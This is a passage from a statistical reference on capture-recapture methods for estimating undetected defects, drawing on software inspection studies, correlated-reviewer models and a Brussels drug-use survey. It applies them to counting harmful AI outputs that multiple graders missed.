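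Two of the documents were generic, one for a cash machine and one for a parking garage. They were 16 or 17 pages long and contained 29 and 27 defects. The other two were 27-page specifications for NASA's satellite ground support software, with 15 to 18 defects. Basili's team reworded parts of the documents between the experiments, so Briand and co-authors treated them as eight documents. Six to eight people had inspected each one.

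The experimenters had put back real mistakes that the writers had made in drafting the generic documents or that developers had discovered later in the NASA projects. This avoids the problem of planted defects that are too easy to find, but the "true" totals include only defects that somebody eventually noticed. Any defect that everyone missed is absent from both the estimate and the total used to check it, so the estimates' real errors may be larger than the measured ones.

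Two people merged the inspectors' lists so that different descriptions of the same defect would count once. The experimenters knew all the defects in advance, so false positives were not a problem.

To see how team size affected the estimates, the researchers formed every possible virtual team from the inspectors of each document. Six inspectors, for example, make 15 pairs and 20 trios. Across the eight documents this gave 139 pairs, 211 trios, 195 teams of four, 113 of five and 41 of six. Combining inspectors this way was legitimate because they had never met to discuss their findings. A tester with six graders and a batch of outputs in which the harmful ones are known could run the same check on their own panel.

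For each team, Briand and co-authors calculated six estimates, based on four models:

- all defects equally visible and all inspectors equally good
- inspectors of different ability, as in the Bell Labs model
- defects of different visibility, estimated by the jackknife and by one of Chao's formulas
- both kinds of difference at once

They scored each estimate by its relative error, which is the estimated total minus the true total, divided by the true total. A negative error is an undercount. If the median team's error exceeded 20% in either direction, they considered the estimates too inaccurate to use.

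| Estimator | Median error, two inspectors | Median error, three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Equal defects, equal inspectors | −35.8% | −27.6% |
| Equal defects, different inspectors (maximum likelihood) | −44.8% | −34.5% |
| Different defects, equal inspectors (jackknife) | −51.7% | −27.6% |

With two inspectors, the jackknife, which was designed for uneven visibility, did worst because it cannot add more than half of what the pair found. The crudest model did best, which surprised the researchers, probably because its two errors partly cancelled. It ignores differences between inspectors, which raises the estimate, and differences between defects, which lowers it. This is a poor reason to choose the model, because the result depends on how much the inspectors differ.

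Chao's estimators had median errors closer to zero, but they were occasionally far off. With three inspectors, one estimate was 15 times the true number of defects. A manager would probably discard an estimate that high, but would have no obvious way to tell that an estimate of two or three times the true number was wrong. Chao's formula for uneven visibility also produced no estimate for 12.8% of the teams with fewer than four inspectors, usually because no defect had been found exactly twice.

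The estimates improved with four inspectors. The models that allowed for uneven visibility had median errors of between 5% and 16%, and the jackknife always produced an estimate. In statistical tests on the eight documents with four inspectors, allowing for differences between defects significantly reduced the error of the simplest model (p = 0.031), but allowing for differences between inspectors did not (p = 0.248). Briand and colleagues warned that this result might not apply to a team that mixes beginners with experts, since the NASA inspectors were all experienced. The same caution applies to a panel that combines a large and a small language model.

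They advised against using the method with fewer than four inspectors unless someone had shown that it worked in the organization concerned. They recommended the jackknife for four or five inspectors. With five or more, they thought Chao's estimator for uneven visibility might also help, since extreme overestimates became less likely. They treated overestimates and underestimates as equally bad in the comparison, although they thought underestimates could do substantially more harm in practice.

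The researchers tried correcting the estimates for their usual error, setting the correction for each document from the other documents. For example, if the jackknife gives pairs of inspectors a total that is 52% too low, one could multiply it by 2.07. The correction brought the overall median error close to zero but did little for individual documents, because the size of the undercount differed so much between them. Multiplying by 2.07 would leave an estimate that was 70% too low still 38% too low, and would make one that was 20% too low 66% too high. The correction also multiplied the variance of the two-inspector jackknife by 3.7.

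Switching between methods worked better. Wohlin and Runeson had proposed sorting defects by how many inspectors found each one, then fitting a curve to those counts and extending it to estimate how many defects nobody found. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models*, by Briand, El-Emam and Freimut (1998), describes a procedure that chooses between this curve and a capture–recapture estimate. On real inspection data, the procedure's typical estimate was only as accurate as either method's alone, but it avoided the extreme errors.

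### Two inspectors and the decision to re-inspect

Code inspections often involve only two inspectors, and Briand and co-authors had little to offer for teams that small. El-Emam and Laitenberger started from the decision that the estimate is meant to inform. If 30 defects exist and a pair has found 20, an estimate of 24 is 20% too low and implies that the pair found 83% of the defects instead of 67%. If the company requires inspectors to find at least 57%, the document passes either way, so the error is harmless.

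Their simulation gave every document 30 defects, easy or hard in varying proportions, and ran 1,000 inspections under each of 48 conditions. The company's threshold was either 57%, the average in their literature review, or 70%, which the review identified as the most likely value. They compared the Chapman estimate's decisions with what most companies did in practice, which was never to inspect anything twice. The following conditions, all with the 57% threshold, show the range of results. The last column follows from the one before it, since one fixed rule is right whenever the other is wrong:

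| Each inspector's chance of finding a defect | Average share the pair found | Median error of Chapman | Chapman right | Never re-inspect right | Always re-inspect right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% for all 30 | 70% | −3% | 82.0% | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| 72% for 20, 8% for 10 | 67% | −27% | 94.5% | 94.6% | 5.4% |
| 30% for 20, 20% for 10 | 46% | −20% | 47.1% | 9.3% | 90.7% |
| 18% for all 30 | 33% | −33% | 62.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
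| 72% for 10, 8% for 20 | 41% | −53% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 99.7% |

With the 57% threshold, the estimate led to better decisions than never re-inspecting in 39 of the 48 conditions. The other nine were the conditions in which the pair exceeded the threshold on average, so passing everything was usually right. In the 2001 journal version, El-Emam and Laitenberger described the estimator's decision accuracy as relatively high.

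That conclusion depends on a weak comparison. Averaged over all 48 conditions, the estimate was right 47% of the time, compared with 24% for never re-inspecting and 76% for always re-inspecting. The estimate beat both fixed rules in just one condition, by a tenth of a percentage point. Re-inspecting everything is expensive, and the conditions were not a representative sample of real projects. Still, the simulation gives little reason to pass a document on the basis of a pair's estimate.

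The last row of the table is the most worrying for anyone counting harmful outputs. The inspectors find most of the easy defects and almost none of the hard ones, so they agree closely and appear thorough. They have found 41% of the defects, but the estimate implies that they have found nearly 90%, and the document passes in 98% of the simulated inspections. The pair whose members each find only 18% of the defects gets a better decision, because their two short lists seldom overlap much and the estimate varies enough that the document fails more than half the time. The simulation's designers acknowledged that it is awkward for a method to rely on its own imprecision to reach the right decision, and noted that its accuracy was often below 70%.

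The jackknife does even worse here. Its estimate of the total is never more than one and a half times the number found, so a pair of reviewers using it will always appear to have found at least two thirds of the defects. With a 57% threshold, it can never lead to a second inspection, and in the simulation every document passed in all 48 conditions.

The simulation also checks the formula for the undercount. With 20 easy defects and 10 hard ones, the CV is 0.595, so the formula predicts an error of −26%, and the simulated median was −27%. With 10 easy and 20 hard, the CV is 1.028, the predicted error is −51%, and the simulated median was −53%. But when El-Emam and Laitenberger kept the first mixture and made the inspectors much weaker, the median error grew to −43%. The two inspectors then had only one or two defects in common on average, and the formula applies when counts are large. When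 inspectors find few defects, the typical undercount can be considerably worse than uneven visibility alone would produce.

### How many reviewers are enough

Biologists' handbooks recommend at least five trapping sessions and preferably seven or ten, but Briand and colleagues found no quantitative justification for this rule. Their own minimum of four inspectors is better supported, though it comes from eight versions of four documents. They also cite a study by James Miller in which some estimators worked reasonably well with three inspectors.

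*The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008), by Gursimran Walia, Jeffrey Carver and Nachiappan Nagappan, used data from 73 inspectors to determine how many inspectors each estimator needed to come within 5% to 20% of the true total. Sample-coverage estimators, which nobody had previously applied to inspections, performed best. They start from the proportion of findings that only one reviewer reported. If that proportion is low, the reviewers have probably found most of the defects they are able to find. A later study of teams with varying numbers and types of inspectors, *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors*, also concluded that sample-coverage estimators needed the fewest people.

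The number of failures also matters. *The Effect of the Number of Defects on Estimates* (Walia and Carver, 2008) found that a document must contain at least 10 to 23 faults, depending on the estimator, before the method is usable. In the NASA data, going from six defects to twelve greatly improved the median error of Chao's estimators, but further increases made little difference to it. More defects also made extreme estimates rarer. A safety tester can easily add a fourth automated grader but may have more trouble finding enough failures, because a model that rarely misbehaves may not produce 20 harmful outputs in the whole sample.

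Most of these tests used documents whose defects the experimenters already knew. For *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* (2008), Walia and Carver instead used requirements documents that students had written for real course projects and then inspected twice. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. In *Evaluating the effect of the number of naturally occurring faults* (2009), they found that estimators generally undercounted but improved as the number of faults rose. In both papers, they judged the estimates good enough for deciding whether to inspect again. That judgment is less secure than one based on known defects, because nobody knows the real number of faults in such documents.

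Sampling error adds to the uncertainty about which estimator to use. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, observed that most research had concentrated on single best estimates, although an interval gives a manager more information. Even with a four-person team's accuracy, the estimated number of missed defects can be far off. If the team has found 80 of 100 defects and its estimate of the total is 16% too low, at 84, the estimated number missed is 4 instead of 20.

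Most of the evaluations that Ahrefors and colleagues surveyed in 2004 still favored the jackknife. Those evaluations had not compared it with the sample-coverage estimators that the study of 73 inspectors favored four years later.

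## Reviewers who miss the same things: models of correlated inspectors

The estimators that Briand and colleagues compared on the NASA documents all assume that inspectors work independently, even those that allow some defects to be harder to find. Two graders can break this assumption even when every failure is equally visible. They may have compared notes, followed the same checklist or learned from the same examples, so the other is likely to miss a failure that one of them misses. In *The applications of capture-recapture models to epidemiological data*, Chao, Tsay and colleagues distinguish this local dependence between lists from the dependence that arises when some cases are easier to detect than others.

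### How far dependence moves the estimate

El-Emam and Laitenberger set the odds ratio to 1 to get the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. Solving for the "neither" cell without fixing the odds ratio shows how wrong the estimate is when the reviewers are not independent:

true missed count = odds ratio × (only A × only B ÷ both)

The part in brackets is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the missed count, so the true count is that estimate multiplied by the odds ratio. This identity holds for any table with some overlap, whatever made the reviewers agree. In the 40/30/20 example, the estimated missed count is 10. If the odds ratio is 2, the reviewers missed 20, and if it is one half, they missed 5. The total changes proportionally much less, from 60 to 70 or 55.

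### Two causes, one table

In the earlier example of 50 blatant and 50 subtle outputs, two separate graders both caught 34, each caught 16 alone and both missed 34. Now suppose that all 100 harmful outputs are equally visible, and each grader has a 50% chance of catching any one of them. Grader B copies A's verdict on 36 of the outputs, chosen at random, and judges the other 64 alone. A catches half of the 36, so both graders catch 18 of them and both miss 18. The other 64 fall evenly into the four cells, 16 in each:

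| | B found it | B missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A found it | 18 + 16 = 34 | 16 | 50 |
| A missed it | 16 | 18 + 16 = 34 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The correlation between the graders' findings is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The graders' findings overlap on 34% of the outputs, where independence would give 25%, so the covariance is 0.09. Each standard deviation is 0.5, so the correlation is 0.09 ÷ 0.25 = 0.36. The odds ratio is 34 × 34 ÷ (16 × 16), or about 4.5. Multiplying the estimate of 7.5 missed outputs by this ratio gives the true number, 34.

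The two populations produce the same table, so no calculation on two graders' findings can distinguish copying from uneven visibility. But the two causes need different remedies. If B stops copying, the overlap falls to 25 on average and the estimated total rises to 100, which is correct. That remedy can't help with the blatant and subtle outputs, because their graders were already working separately.

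Adding a term for dependence does not solve the problem either. *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (Chatterjee and Mukherjee, 2014) studies a model that includes the factor by which an item's presence on the first list raises its chance of appearing on the second. For the two graders, raising this factor from 1 to 2 raises the estimated number of outputs they both missed from 7.5 to 31. The model has four unknowns and only three counts to fit, so many combinations fit equally well. Bayesian methods can still give an answer by starting from a range of plausible factors, but Chatterjee and Mukherjee note that even a flat prior adds information, because somebody has to choose its limits.

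### Chun's correlation method

Chun (2006), in *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model*, proposed using the correlation between inspectors as an input. A conference paper from the same year, *Analysis of Software Quality via a Goal Programming Approach*, sets out the steps. The first is to write the correlation between two inspectors as a function of the number of errors they missed:

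correlation = (both × missed − only A × only B) ÷ √[A's count × B's count × (total − A's count) × (total − B's count)]

The total is the number found plus the number missed, so the missed count is the only unknown. For the two graders, the correlation is −0.32 if they missed nothing, 0 if they missed 7.5 and 0.36 if they missed 34. It rises towards 0.68 as the missed count grows without limit. The correlation therefore determines the missed count, and the Lincoln–Petersen estimate assumes that the correlation is zero.

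Three inspectors form three pairs, and four form six. Chun puts the pairs' correlations in a matrix and gives each a target value. All the correlations depend on the same unknown, the number of errors that every inspector missed, so usually no single number makes every correlation match its target. Chun chooses the number that minimizes the weighted sum of the gaps between the correlations and their targets, with more weight on pairs that together found more distinct errors. Operations researchers call this kind of compromise goal programming.

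The target correlations are supposed to come from past inspections. When there are none, Chun calculates the lowest correlation that the counts allow, by assuming that the inspectors missed nothing, and the highest, by assuming that they missed infinitely many errors. The target is a weighted average of the two, with a weight of 0.6 on the lowest. For the graders, the target is 0.6 × (−0.32) + 0.4 × 0.68 = 0.08, which gives an estimate of 10.7 missed outputs, when the true number is 34.

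The estimate of unseen failures depends on the choice of weight, which is an assumption. Chun recommends equal weights because no theory suggests anything else, and reports that 0.5 or 0.6 worked well in practice. For two equally good inspectors, a weight of 0.6 always makes the estimated missed count two thirds of what each inspector found alone, regardless of how many failures both found. Two graders who each found 16 failures alone would get an estimate of 10.7 missed whether they had 34 failures in common or four.

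Chun tested the default version on 24 invented tables for two inspectors. Each table had 100 errors, of which the pair had found 80. These five show the range:

| First inspector | Second inspector | Both | Lincoln–Petersen | Chapman | Chun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 60 | 81.7 | 81.6 | 86.7 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 90.0 | 89.8 | 93.3 |
| 40 | 70 | 30 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 93.3 |
| 50 | 50 | 20 | 125.0 | 122.9 | 100.0 |
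| 35 | 50 | 5 | 350.0 | 305.0 | 104.3 |

Over all 24 tables, the average error was 5.2% for Chun's method, 38% for Chapman and 44% for Lincoln–Petersen. On 42 tables for three inspectors, Chun's method had an average error of 3.3%, compared with 13% to 15% for the three methods that assume independence.

These results are weak evidence of accuracy, because neither the true total nor the number found varied across the 66 tables. Adding a quarter to the number found would have given the exact total every time. Chun's estimates for two inspectors all lay between 86.7 and 104.3. If the true total had been 200 and the inspectors had found the same 80 errors, their counts could have been identical, and the estimates would then have been about half the true total.

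Much of the advantage of Chun's method also came from tables with unusually little overlap, where Lincoln–Petersen estimates are far too high. In the ten two-inspector tables with more overlap than chance would produce, which is the usual worry, the average error was 8.5% for Chun's method and 11.3% for Lincoln–Petersen.

The version with targets from past inspections is more promising, since a target of 0.36 would give an estimate of exactly 34 missed outputs for the graders. But a past correlation is only as accurate as the past count of missed failures. Suppose the graders reviewed a similar batch last year and only 17 of the 34 outputs they missed were ever found. That batch would give a correlation of 0.20, and using it as this year's target would give 17 missed outputs again, repeating last year's undercount. Small errors in the target also matter more as the correlation rises. A target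 of 0.3 gives 26 missed outputs, 0.4 gives 41 and 0.5 gives 73.

### Collaboration and specialization

Ebrahimi (1997), in *On the statistical analysis of the number of errors remaining*, had already proposed a procedure for design reviews that does not require independent reviewers. Briand and colleagues describe it as an extension of the Bell Labs model that covers collaboration, which increases the overlap in what reviewers find, and specialization, which reduces it.

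The method has to handle both, because they push the estimate in opposite directions. The security and style specialists described earlier had 16 defects in common, 34 each alone and 16 that both missed. Their odds ratio is 16 × 16 ÷ (34 × 34), or 0.22, which brings the Lincoln–Petersen missed count down from 72 to 16. An automatic upward correction, which suits graders who copy each other, would make this estimate worse. Chun points out that a company may choose specialists so that nothing is overlooked, in which case a small overlap means the plan is working.

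Briand and colleagues left Ebrahimi's estimator out of their comparison, so their results are not evidence for or against it. They included only estimators from biology, and they expected Ebrahimi's to give much the same estimate as maximum likelihood because the NASA inspectors had neither collaborated nor specialized. A later paper, *Bayesian capture-recapture methods for error detection and estimation of population size*, addresses both uneven detectability and dependence.

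### Dependence in real inspections

When experimenters know the true number of defects, they can measure how far two inspectors' findings depart from independence. A convenient measure is the coefficient of covariation:

coefficient = (true total × both) ÷ (A's count × B's count) − 1

The coefficient is zero when the findings are independent, positive when they overlap more than expected by chance, and negative when they overlap less. For the two graders it is 100 × 34 ÷ 2,500 − 1, or 0.36. In most published inspection datasets it is not zero, and it closely follows the error of the estimates.

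For two inspectors, the second of these findings follows from arithmetic, because the Lincoln–Petersen estimate always equals the true total divided by one plus the coefficient. In practice nobody knows the true total, so the coefficient has to be calculated from an estimate, which limits its use as a warning. If that estimate is Lincoln–Petersen, the coefficient is always zero, however dependent the inspectors are. Another estimator can give a different value, but that value measures how far the estimator disagrees with Lincoln–Petersen.

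A large body of data from one earlier experiment showed no sign of dependence between individual inspectors. Most of these measurements come from experiments in which people read alone, so they may not apply to inspectors who talk to each other or to graders built on the same model.

In *Inspecções de software usando modelos de captura-recaptura na estimação de falhas*, Alpizar-Jara, Infante and Martins looked for dependence with models that biologists use for animals that learn. An animal that found food in a trap may come back, and one that was frightened may stay away, so the probability of capture changes after the first capture. Briand and colleagues had set these models aside because the models require an order of capture, and inspectors who read at the same time have none. Alpizar-Jara and colleagues replied that one could order inspectors by ability. They also argued that if inspectors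 discuss their findings, the first detection of a fault may alert the others to faults of that type.

Alpizar-Jara and colleagues reanalysed data that Thelin and colleagues published in 2002, from 27 university students who inspected a taxi management system. The system contained 37 known faults, and the students found 33 of them. Alpizar-Jara and colleagues divided and ordered the students in 16 ways, and in 13 of them the standard selection procedure chose an order-effect model or listed one as an option. They propose treating such a result as a sign that the inspectors may not be independent.

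The indicator can also react when some faults are easier to see than others. Easy faults tend to be found early and then found again, so later detections look more likely than first ones even if the reviewers haven't talked to each other. The models also did poorly at estimating the total number of faults, which was 37. With the students in their published order, the estimate was 47, with an interval from 33 to 75. Sorting the same students by how many faults they had found doesn't change who found what, but it lowered the estimate to 33, which would mean that they had missed nothing. In two of the three sorted versions, the interval ran from 33 to 33.

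### When more reviewers help

A third reviewer, C, can help to test whether A and B find failures independently, because C finds some failures that both A and B missed. We can therefore fill in all four cells of the table for A and B using only the failures C found, and calculate the odds ratio from them.

Suppose a third grader, C, joins the two who agreed because B copied 36 of A's verdicts. C works alone and also catches half of the failures. Of the 50 failures C caught, A and B both caught 17, A alone caught 8, B alone caught 8, and both missed 17. The odds ratio is 17 × 17 ÷ (8 × 8), or 4.5. Among the failures C missed, A and B again both caught 17 and each caught 8 that the other missed. If the same odds ratio applies there, all three graders missed 4.5 × 8 × 8 ÷ 17, or 17 failures, which is the true number.

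Epidemiologists do this calculation with log-linear models, which add a term for each pair of lists that may be dependent. *A three-source capture-recapture estimate of the number of new HIV diagnoses* states the price: the analyst still has to assume that there is no interaction of the highest order. For three graders, this means that the odds ratio between A and B is the same among the outputs C missed as among those C found. The data cannot test this, because one of the cells among C's misses is the missed count itself. Applying the calculation to five invented populations of 100 harmful outputs shows how much depends on it:

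| How the three graders' findings are related | Estimated missed by all | Actually missed by all |
|---|---|---|
| B copies 36 of A's verdicts, C works alone | 17 | 17 |
| B and C both copy the same 36 of A's verdicts | 26 | 26 |
| No copying; 50 outputs with an 80% chance, 50 with 20% | 26 | 26 |
| No copying; 50 outputs with an 80% chance, 50 with 10% | 14 | 37 |
| A and B each pass half their findings to C | 9.7 | 12.5 |

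The second and third populations produce identical counts in all eight cells, so even with three graders, the counts may not distinguish copying from uneven visibility. The estimate is right for both only because each example is symmetrical. In the fourth row, where the subtle outputs are slightly harder to find, the estimate is more than 60% too low. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture-recapture models* (2004) shows that even if every item has some minimum chance of detection, the total cannot be identified unless the analyst assumes a particular family of distributions for those chances.

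In the last row, A and B are independent and C catches half of whatever they do not pass on. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) studies the equivalent in public health, where a clinic that keeps one list refers patients to a service that keeps another. It shows that such referrals often violate the highest-order assumption and can seriously bias the estimate. But in the disease surveillance simulations in *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology with Applications to Pertussis and Pneumococcal Invasive Disease*, a log-linear model was the only one tested that fully corrected for referrals, though it gave an underestimate in the most complicated scenario.

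Adding many more reviewers helps if the problem is uneven visibility and every failure has a reasonable chance of discovery. It does not help if they all share the same mistakes. The table below compares the blatant and subtle outputs with a panel that takes 36 of its verdicts from one set of shared notes, half of them wrong. Both populations contain 100 harmful outputs, and the estimates of the total are Chao's:

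| Graders | Uneven visibility: missed | Uneven visibility: estimated total | Shared notes: missed | Shared notes: estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 73.5 | 34 | 73.5 |
| 3 | 26 | 82.0 | 26 | 82.0 |
| 4 | 21 | 91.0 | 22 | 82.0 |
| 6 | 13 | 99.3 | 19 | 82.0 |

With shared notes, the estimate settles at 82 because the notes lead every grader to wrongly pass the same 18 outputs. Each new grader finds a few more of the other 82. At six graders, the panel appears to have missed one output, when it has missed 19. A grader who had not seen the notes would catch half of the 18.

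Real inspections also show limited gains. In the NASA data, the typical error changed little beyond four inspectors. With six inspectors, the maximum likelihood estimators that treat all defects as equally visible still undercounted heavily. The 27 students are a more extreme case. They found an average of 10 of the 37 faults each, or 27%. Together they missed four, although the expected number would have been less than a hundredth of a fault if they had been independent and the faults equally visible.

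Two independent reviewers can give a better estimate than a large panel. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) allows any number of lists but assumes that the analyst knows two that are independent after accounting for recorded characteristics of the items. In the example where A and B pass findings to C, A and B are such a pair. They each find 50 outputs, 25 of them in common, so the Lincoln–Petersen estimate from their lists is exactly 100. The tester cannot tell from the overlaps alone which pair is independent, and so has to know how the graders were trained and what they saw.

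## A drug-use survey in Brussels: bounds in place of independence

A tester who does not know which two graders are independent cannot find out by collecting more overlap data. The number of failures that nobody found remains unknown no matter how many reviewers search the material, and reviewing more outputs makes only the other counts more precise.

Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, treat this as a missing-data problem. They show that any estimate of the total depends on an assumed link between the observed cells and the empty one. For any number of reviewers, their link amounts to

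missed by all = k × (product of the odd cells ÷ product of the even cells)

An odd cell holds the failures that an odd number of reviewers found, and an even cell holds those that a nonzero even number found. With two reviewers, k is the odds ratio. With three, k is A and B's odds ratio among the failures C missed, divided by their odds ratio among the failures C found. The usual log-linear model assumes there is no highest-order interaction, which sets k to 1, but every other positive value fits the observed cells equally well. With four or more reviewers, k compares ratios of odds ratios, and Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues doubt that an analyst could even judge whether it is above or below 1.

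Sorting failures into hidden classes, with reviewers working independently within each class, does not remove the problem. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prove that such a model determines the total only if there are at least twice as many reviewers as classes. Even a split into blatant and subtle failures therefore needs at least four reviewers, and the tester still has to assume there is no third class that no reviewer can detect.

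The choice of assumption can change the estimate a great deal. Four lists of civilian casualties in the 1999 Kosovo war contain 4,400 different people. If the four lists have no highest-order interaction, the estimated total is 16,941. If two of them, from interviews by the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch, are independent of each other, the estimate is 9,691, which is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate from those two lists. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer the second assumption because the two organizations interviewed refugees in similar places and made no overt effort to include or exclude each other's witnesses. The researchers think nobody should publish an estimate without an argument of this kind for its assumption.

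### Three overlapping lists

A less drastic option is to assume a range for the dependence and report every total that fits it. Statisticians call this partial identification. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, used it to estimate how many people inject drugs in Brussels. They had three lists from early 2019: 169 people from a fieldwork survey, 167 from two drug treatment centres and 90 from a crisis shelter. Together the lists contained 306 different people:

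| Lists | People |
|---|---|
| Fieldwork only | 89 |
| Treatment only | 103 |
| Shelter only | 21 |
| Fieldwork and treatment | 24 |
| Fieldwork and shelter | 29 |
| Treatment and shelter | 13 |
| All three | 27 |

The lists were probably not independent. The fieldwork team gave participants coupons to pass on to other people who injected drugs, and it found the first participants through treatment centres and syringe exchanges. People in contact with these services were therefore more likely to enter the survey.

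If all three lists were independent, the estimated total would be 439 people, with a 95% interval from 397 to 490. A model that allows dependence between every pair of lists but no three-way interaction gives 880, with an interval from 505 to 1,835. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate from the fieldwork and shelter lists alone is 272, which is less than the 306 people already found.

That impossible result shows that those two lists overlap more than they would if they were independent. Of the people on them, 56 are on both, 113 are on only the fieldwork list and 34 are on only the shelter list. The treatment centres recorded another 103 people who were on neither. The odds ratio is therefore at least 56 × 103 ÷ (113 × 34), or 1.5, and anyone missing from all three lists raises it. Used this way, a third list gives only a minimum for the odds ratio between the other two.

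Sun and colleagues supplied the maximum by assumption. Multiplying a pair's Lincoln–Petersen missed count by an assumed odds ratio, as in the previous section, and adding the people on either list gives a total:

| Pair | Odds ratio 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork and treatment | 553 | 1,090 | 1,627 | 2,969 |
| Fieldwork and shelter | 272 | 409 | 546 | 889 |
| Treatment and shelter | 376 | 693 | 1,011 | 1,805 |

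The true total must fall within the limits for all three pairs. If every odds ratio lies between 1 and 10, the total is between 553, the lower limit from the first pair, and 889, the upper limit from the second.

These calculations treat the counts as exact. To allow for sampling error, Sun and colleagues took each possible total in turn and used simulated data to test whether the observed counts were compatible with that total and the assumed limits. The 95% interval contains the totals that passed:

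| Limits on each odds ratio | Totals that fit the counts exactly | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 to 3 | 374 to 409 | 313 to 542 |
| 1/5 to 5 | 339 to 546 | 306 to 761 |
| 1/10 to 10 | 312 to 889 | 306 to 1,311 |
| 1 to 3 | none | 429 to 561 |
| 1 to 5 | none | 434 to 784 |
| 1 to 10 | 553 to 889 | 436 to 1,310 |

The first three rows allow dependence in either direction, and the last three assume that it is never negative. The narrowest interval, from 429 to 561, comes from limits that contradict the data. If the odds ratios are between 1 and 3, the first pair implies at least 553 people and the second at most 409. The upper limit must be at least about 5.1 for any total to satisfy both. The interval exists only because sampling error might explain this conflict, so its narrowness does not indicate precision.

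The fieldwork and shelter lists always determine the upper end of the range, and they also show the clearest dependence. If the total were 880, as the log-linear model estimates, their odds ratio would be 9.9. A limit of 5 excludes that estimate by assumption, and a limit of 10 barely allows it. An analyst who can defend a limit for only one pair should choose this pair, because the other two do not affect the upper end. Nobody knows the real number of people who inject drugs in Brussels, so the study cannot show which limit was right.

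### Choosing a limit for two graders

The same calculation works for the two graders who both caught 34 harmful outputs and each caught 16 alone. With 66 distinct outputs found and a Lincoln–Petersen missed count of 7.5, each assumed odds ratio gives a total:

| Assumed odds ratio | Missed by both | Total | Share the pair caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 73.5 | 90% |
| 2 | 15 | 81 | 81% |
| 4.5 | 34 | 100 | 66% |
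| 10 | 75 | 141 | 47% |

A tester who believes that the odds ratio is between 1 and 4.5 would report a total between 73.5 and 100. Sampling error widens this range to roughly 68 to 147 if the tester applies the interval formula from the start of this reference at each end, adjusted for the larger missed count.

The limit on the odds ratio has to allow for uneven visibility as well as copying, since either can produce the graders' odds ratio of 4.5. In El-Emam and Laitenberger's worst simulated case, where inspectors found few of the hard defects, the odds ratio is about 7.7. Outputs that neither grader could catch raise it further. If there were 100 of these in addition to the 34 missed outputs, the odds ratio would be 17.8, and even a limit of 10 would exclude the true total.

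The direction of the dependence is often clear from how the lists were made. In a typical case, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease registers, reports a strong suspicion of positive dependence between hospital records and other registers, because the doctors who code the hospital diagnoses often notify the other registers too. Similarly, two graders built on the same language model are more likely to share blind spots than to have opposite ones. This supports a lower limit of 1 but gives no upper limit.

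The best evidence for the upper limit comes from earlier batches whose true totals are known. The tester can calculate the graders' odds ratio in each batch and set the limit above the highest value. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tried limits on data with known totals. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.5 increased the number of intervals that contained the true total from 250 to 271 out of 277. However, a limit that works for one set of reviewers may not work for another, and, as with Chun's target correlations, the earlier count must have been thorough.

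Without such batches, a tester can work backwards from the decision. Suppose a developer will release a model only if fewer than 100 of 1,000 test outputs are harmful. Given the graders' counts, the estimate is below 100 only if the odds ratio is below 4.5, so the tester only has to argue about whether the odds ratio is likely to be below that value. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues used this kind of reasoning for Kosovo. Their estimate of 9,691 would rise to the rival estimate of 16,941 only if the two interview lists had an odds ratio of almost 2, which they considered a lot of dependence. That value is modest by the standards of the Brussels lists, so what counts as a high odds ratio may depend on the setting.

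### Whether the ranges are too wide to use

The Brussels survey was meant to guide the scale of treatment and harm reduction services, but a range of 306 to 1,311 people is little help with that. The lower end is just the number of people already on the lists. Estimates based on language-model graders may have the same problem. Theodoro cites a project that applied capture–recapture to language-model judges counting label errors. The resulting intervals were valid but too wide to improve on a raw count.

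An interval based on independence is narrower only because it leaves out the uncertainty about dependence between the lists. In Brussels, the interval that assumes three independent lists ends at 490, while the interval for one model that allows dependence starts at 535. A planner who saw only the first interval would have no reason to think that the number could be 600.

Choosing the best-fitting model does not solve this either. Sun and colleagues simulated thousands of surveys whose average counts matched those from Brussels, and chose a model for each by BIC, a standard score that rewards close fit and penalizes complexity. The chosen model's 95% interval contained the true total at most about 80% of the time, whatever total they assumed. Intervals based on limits reached 95% when the limits were correct, but had no such guarantee when the limits were false. A mistaken limit can therefore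 mislead a planner just as assuming independence can.

Sun and colleagues recommend that researchers report results for several limits alongside the independence estimates, and explain which limits they prefer and why. Readers who disagree about the dependence can then find the row that matches their view.

A narrow range can also mislead. If the graders had both caught 60 outputs and each had caught only three that the other missed, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the missed count would be 0.15, and even an odds ratio of 10 would raise it only to 1.5. But two copies of the same model would also agree almost completely, and they could both have missed 34 outputs, which would mean an odds ratio of about 227. The limit on the odds ratio has to be higher when the graders are more alike, so a tester should not use the same limit for every panel.

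### Independence among what the others missed

With more than two reviewers, a different assumption can give a single estimate instead of bounds. In the simplest version of the method in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (Dulce Rubio and Kennedy, 2024), the analyst groups items by recorded characteristics such as age and location. Within each group, two lists must be independent among the items that all the other lists missed. They can be related in any way among items that at least one other list found, because the missing cell contains only items that every list missed. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* instead requires two lists to be independent across all items with the same characteristics.

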